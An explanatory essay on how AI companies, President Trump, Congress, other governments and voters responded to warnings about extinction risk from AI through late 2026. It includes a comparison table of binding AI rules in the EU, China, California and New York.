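FLI's pause letter of March 2023 asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop on their own. More than 30,000 people signed it. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. In May Google announced that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

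The letter helped start a discussion. In the months that followed, the company heads signed the Statement on AI Risk. In November 2023, Britain held an international summit at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. The promises were voluntary, and each company set its own limits.

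In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support for lifting the ban. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. They had earlier been willing to say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which did not commit them to any specific action.

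Anthropic had gone further than most companies by promising in its safety policy to stop training a model if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while rivals carried on. This is almost a textbook description of the collective-action problem, but the argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

### September 2026 and after

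Coxon resigned after three years working on the main stage of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that neither company was "acting responsibly". SmarterArticles reports that he told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at buying property in the countryside. If he was right, some of them took the danger seriously enough to consider spending their own money because of it, but they kept building AI. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

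On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for limiting how fast AI systems become more capable. His main rivals agreed in public. Altman said that OpenAI would match the first of Anthropic's commitments, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

This is what one would expect of people caught in a race, since someone who enjoyed the gamble would have no reason to ask others to give it up too. Less flattering explanations are also possible, because a general slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead, and endorsing an essay requires no sacrifice. Most players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also broke their pledges when the threshold for disaster was most uncertain.

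AI development showed little sign of slowing in the weeks that followed. On 5 November METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic had given internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Four days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2. The leading companies keep some of their strongest models from the public, which can prevent misuse, but they can still use those models to build the next ones.

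On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, meaning that AI was speeding up, or would soon speed up, the development of better AI. Such acceleration is the first stage of the process that people who fear superintelligence describe. The company said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It was acting on a forecast, as people who warn about AI want companies to do. But it made the announcement in a document that companies file to sell shares to the public, which is an unusual place to give a reason for slowing down.

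The heads of AI companies have heard the warnings and, at least in public, mostly accept them and want AI development to slow down. But they have not taken action that requires them to sacrifice something.

### Trump and Congress

President Donald Trump heard the September warnings and rejected them. When asked on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said that he wasn't, and that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI". Three days later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. His first reply combines disbelief in the danger with concern about losing a race. It isn't clear which matters more to him, but believing that America must win would give him a reason not to look too closely at the danger.

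He soon softened a little. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had become more willing to accept that there was a problem, but his position on binding rules had hardly changed. An executive order of 2 June had already modestly increased federal oversight of the most advanced models (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*).

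Voters didn't reward him for it. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI and 31% approved.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a government department for AI. The penalties are modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. The announcement came several days before Coxon resigned, so the bill can't have been a response to him. Other Democrats wanted milder measures. Senator Chris Van Hollen called on the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a system for testing AI, Common Dreams reports.

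The bill has not become law. After the midterms, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the new Congress. In early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. Strong legislation has become much more likely, but any law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

### Rules already in force

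Several governments do have binding rules for AI developers, most of them passed before the warnings of 2026.

| Place | When the rules took effect | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful general-purpose models, and report serious incidents |
| China | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering many AI services to the public |
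| California | January 2026 | Publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| New York | Signed in December 2025, due in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report safety incidents |

The European rules are the strictest of these on catastrophic risk. Companies can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which lists loss of control over AI among the risks they should assess. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. China acted earliest and requires companies to get permission in advance, which most countries do not. However, the Chinese rules deal mainly with what chatbots say, including about politics. They show that a government can control AI companies when it wants to, but they are not evidence that the Chinese government fears human extinction from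 AI.

California's law shows how warnings can produce a result that is weaker than the one people asked for. In 2024 the state legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying. A year later he signed a law that relies mostly on disclosure. Its full set of duties applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for a violation is $1 million, or at most

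$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

of a year's revenue. A European fine can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, 15 times that share. Neither comes close to the damage that the rules are meant to prevent, so a company that cared only about money would still be underdeterred.

None of these laws limits how capable an AI system may become, or requires a developer to wait until it can show that the system is safe. But they came quickly compared with the limits on leaded petrol and fossil fuels, which took decades. European and American AI laws took effect within three years of the 2023 letter. This comparison makes the AI laws look somewhat better than they are, because the first American rules on leaded petrol reduced the amount of lead, while most AI rules reduce nothing directly. The European Commission had also proposed its law in 2021, before the best-known warnings.

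### Where the warnings stall

Among the American public, warnings about AI fail mainly because people who believe them don't have a strong wish for action. Most Americans tell pollsters that they take the danger seriously and want AI to slow down, but few treat it as an important political issue. Numbness to a disaster that nobody has experienced, along with the feeling that one voter can't do much, explains this better than a widespread love of risk, because people who loved the risk wouldn't want AI to slow down.

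The company heads accept the warnings but don't act on them. The AI race seems the best explanation, though it is hard to separate from the pursuit of profit. The president at first did not believe the warnings, and now he does not want strict rules. His reasons sound like a mixture of doubt about the danger and fear of China.

The risk-taking argument is most plausible when applied to a small group. A few unusually bold people could have started a race that now traps more cautious ones. Nobody can observe what Musk or Altman would do without competitors, because every leading developer has several. But Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise, the rivals' support for Amodei's essay and Trump's talk of winning all point to competition as the explanation. Opinion polls also indicate that most people do not share the founders' supposed boldness.

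Strong laws may eventually come from worries about things voters can already see, rather than from fear of extinction. During the midterm campaign, candidates from both parties talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. In March, 70% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a POLITICO poll in which 37% supported building a data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, after parents blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers.

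Laws like these won't necessarily make extinction less likely. A company can add a warning for teenagers and still train a more dangerous model. But some could help by accident. Local opposition to data centres limits the supply of computing power, whatever its motive, and an agency set up to protect children could later test models for other dangers. Similarly, one reason American regulators required unleaded petrol in the 1970s was that lead ruined the catalytic converters carmakers were fitting to reduce smog.

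Events can also make politicians listen to warnings they have already dismissed. Newsom signed an AI bill a year after vetoing one, and Trump went from talking about a "hoax" to talking about "guardrails" in less than two months. The Argument's Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI an important issue for most voters. For people who think as Hubinger does, waiting for a crisis is dangerous because humanity might not recover from the first real one.
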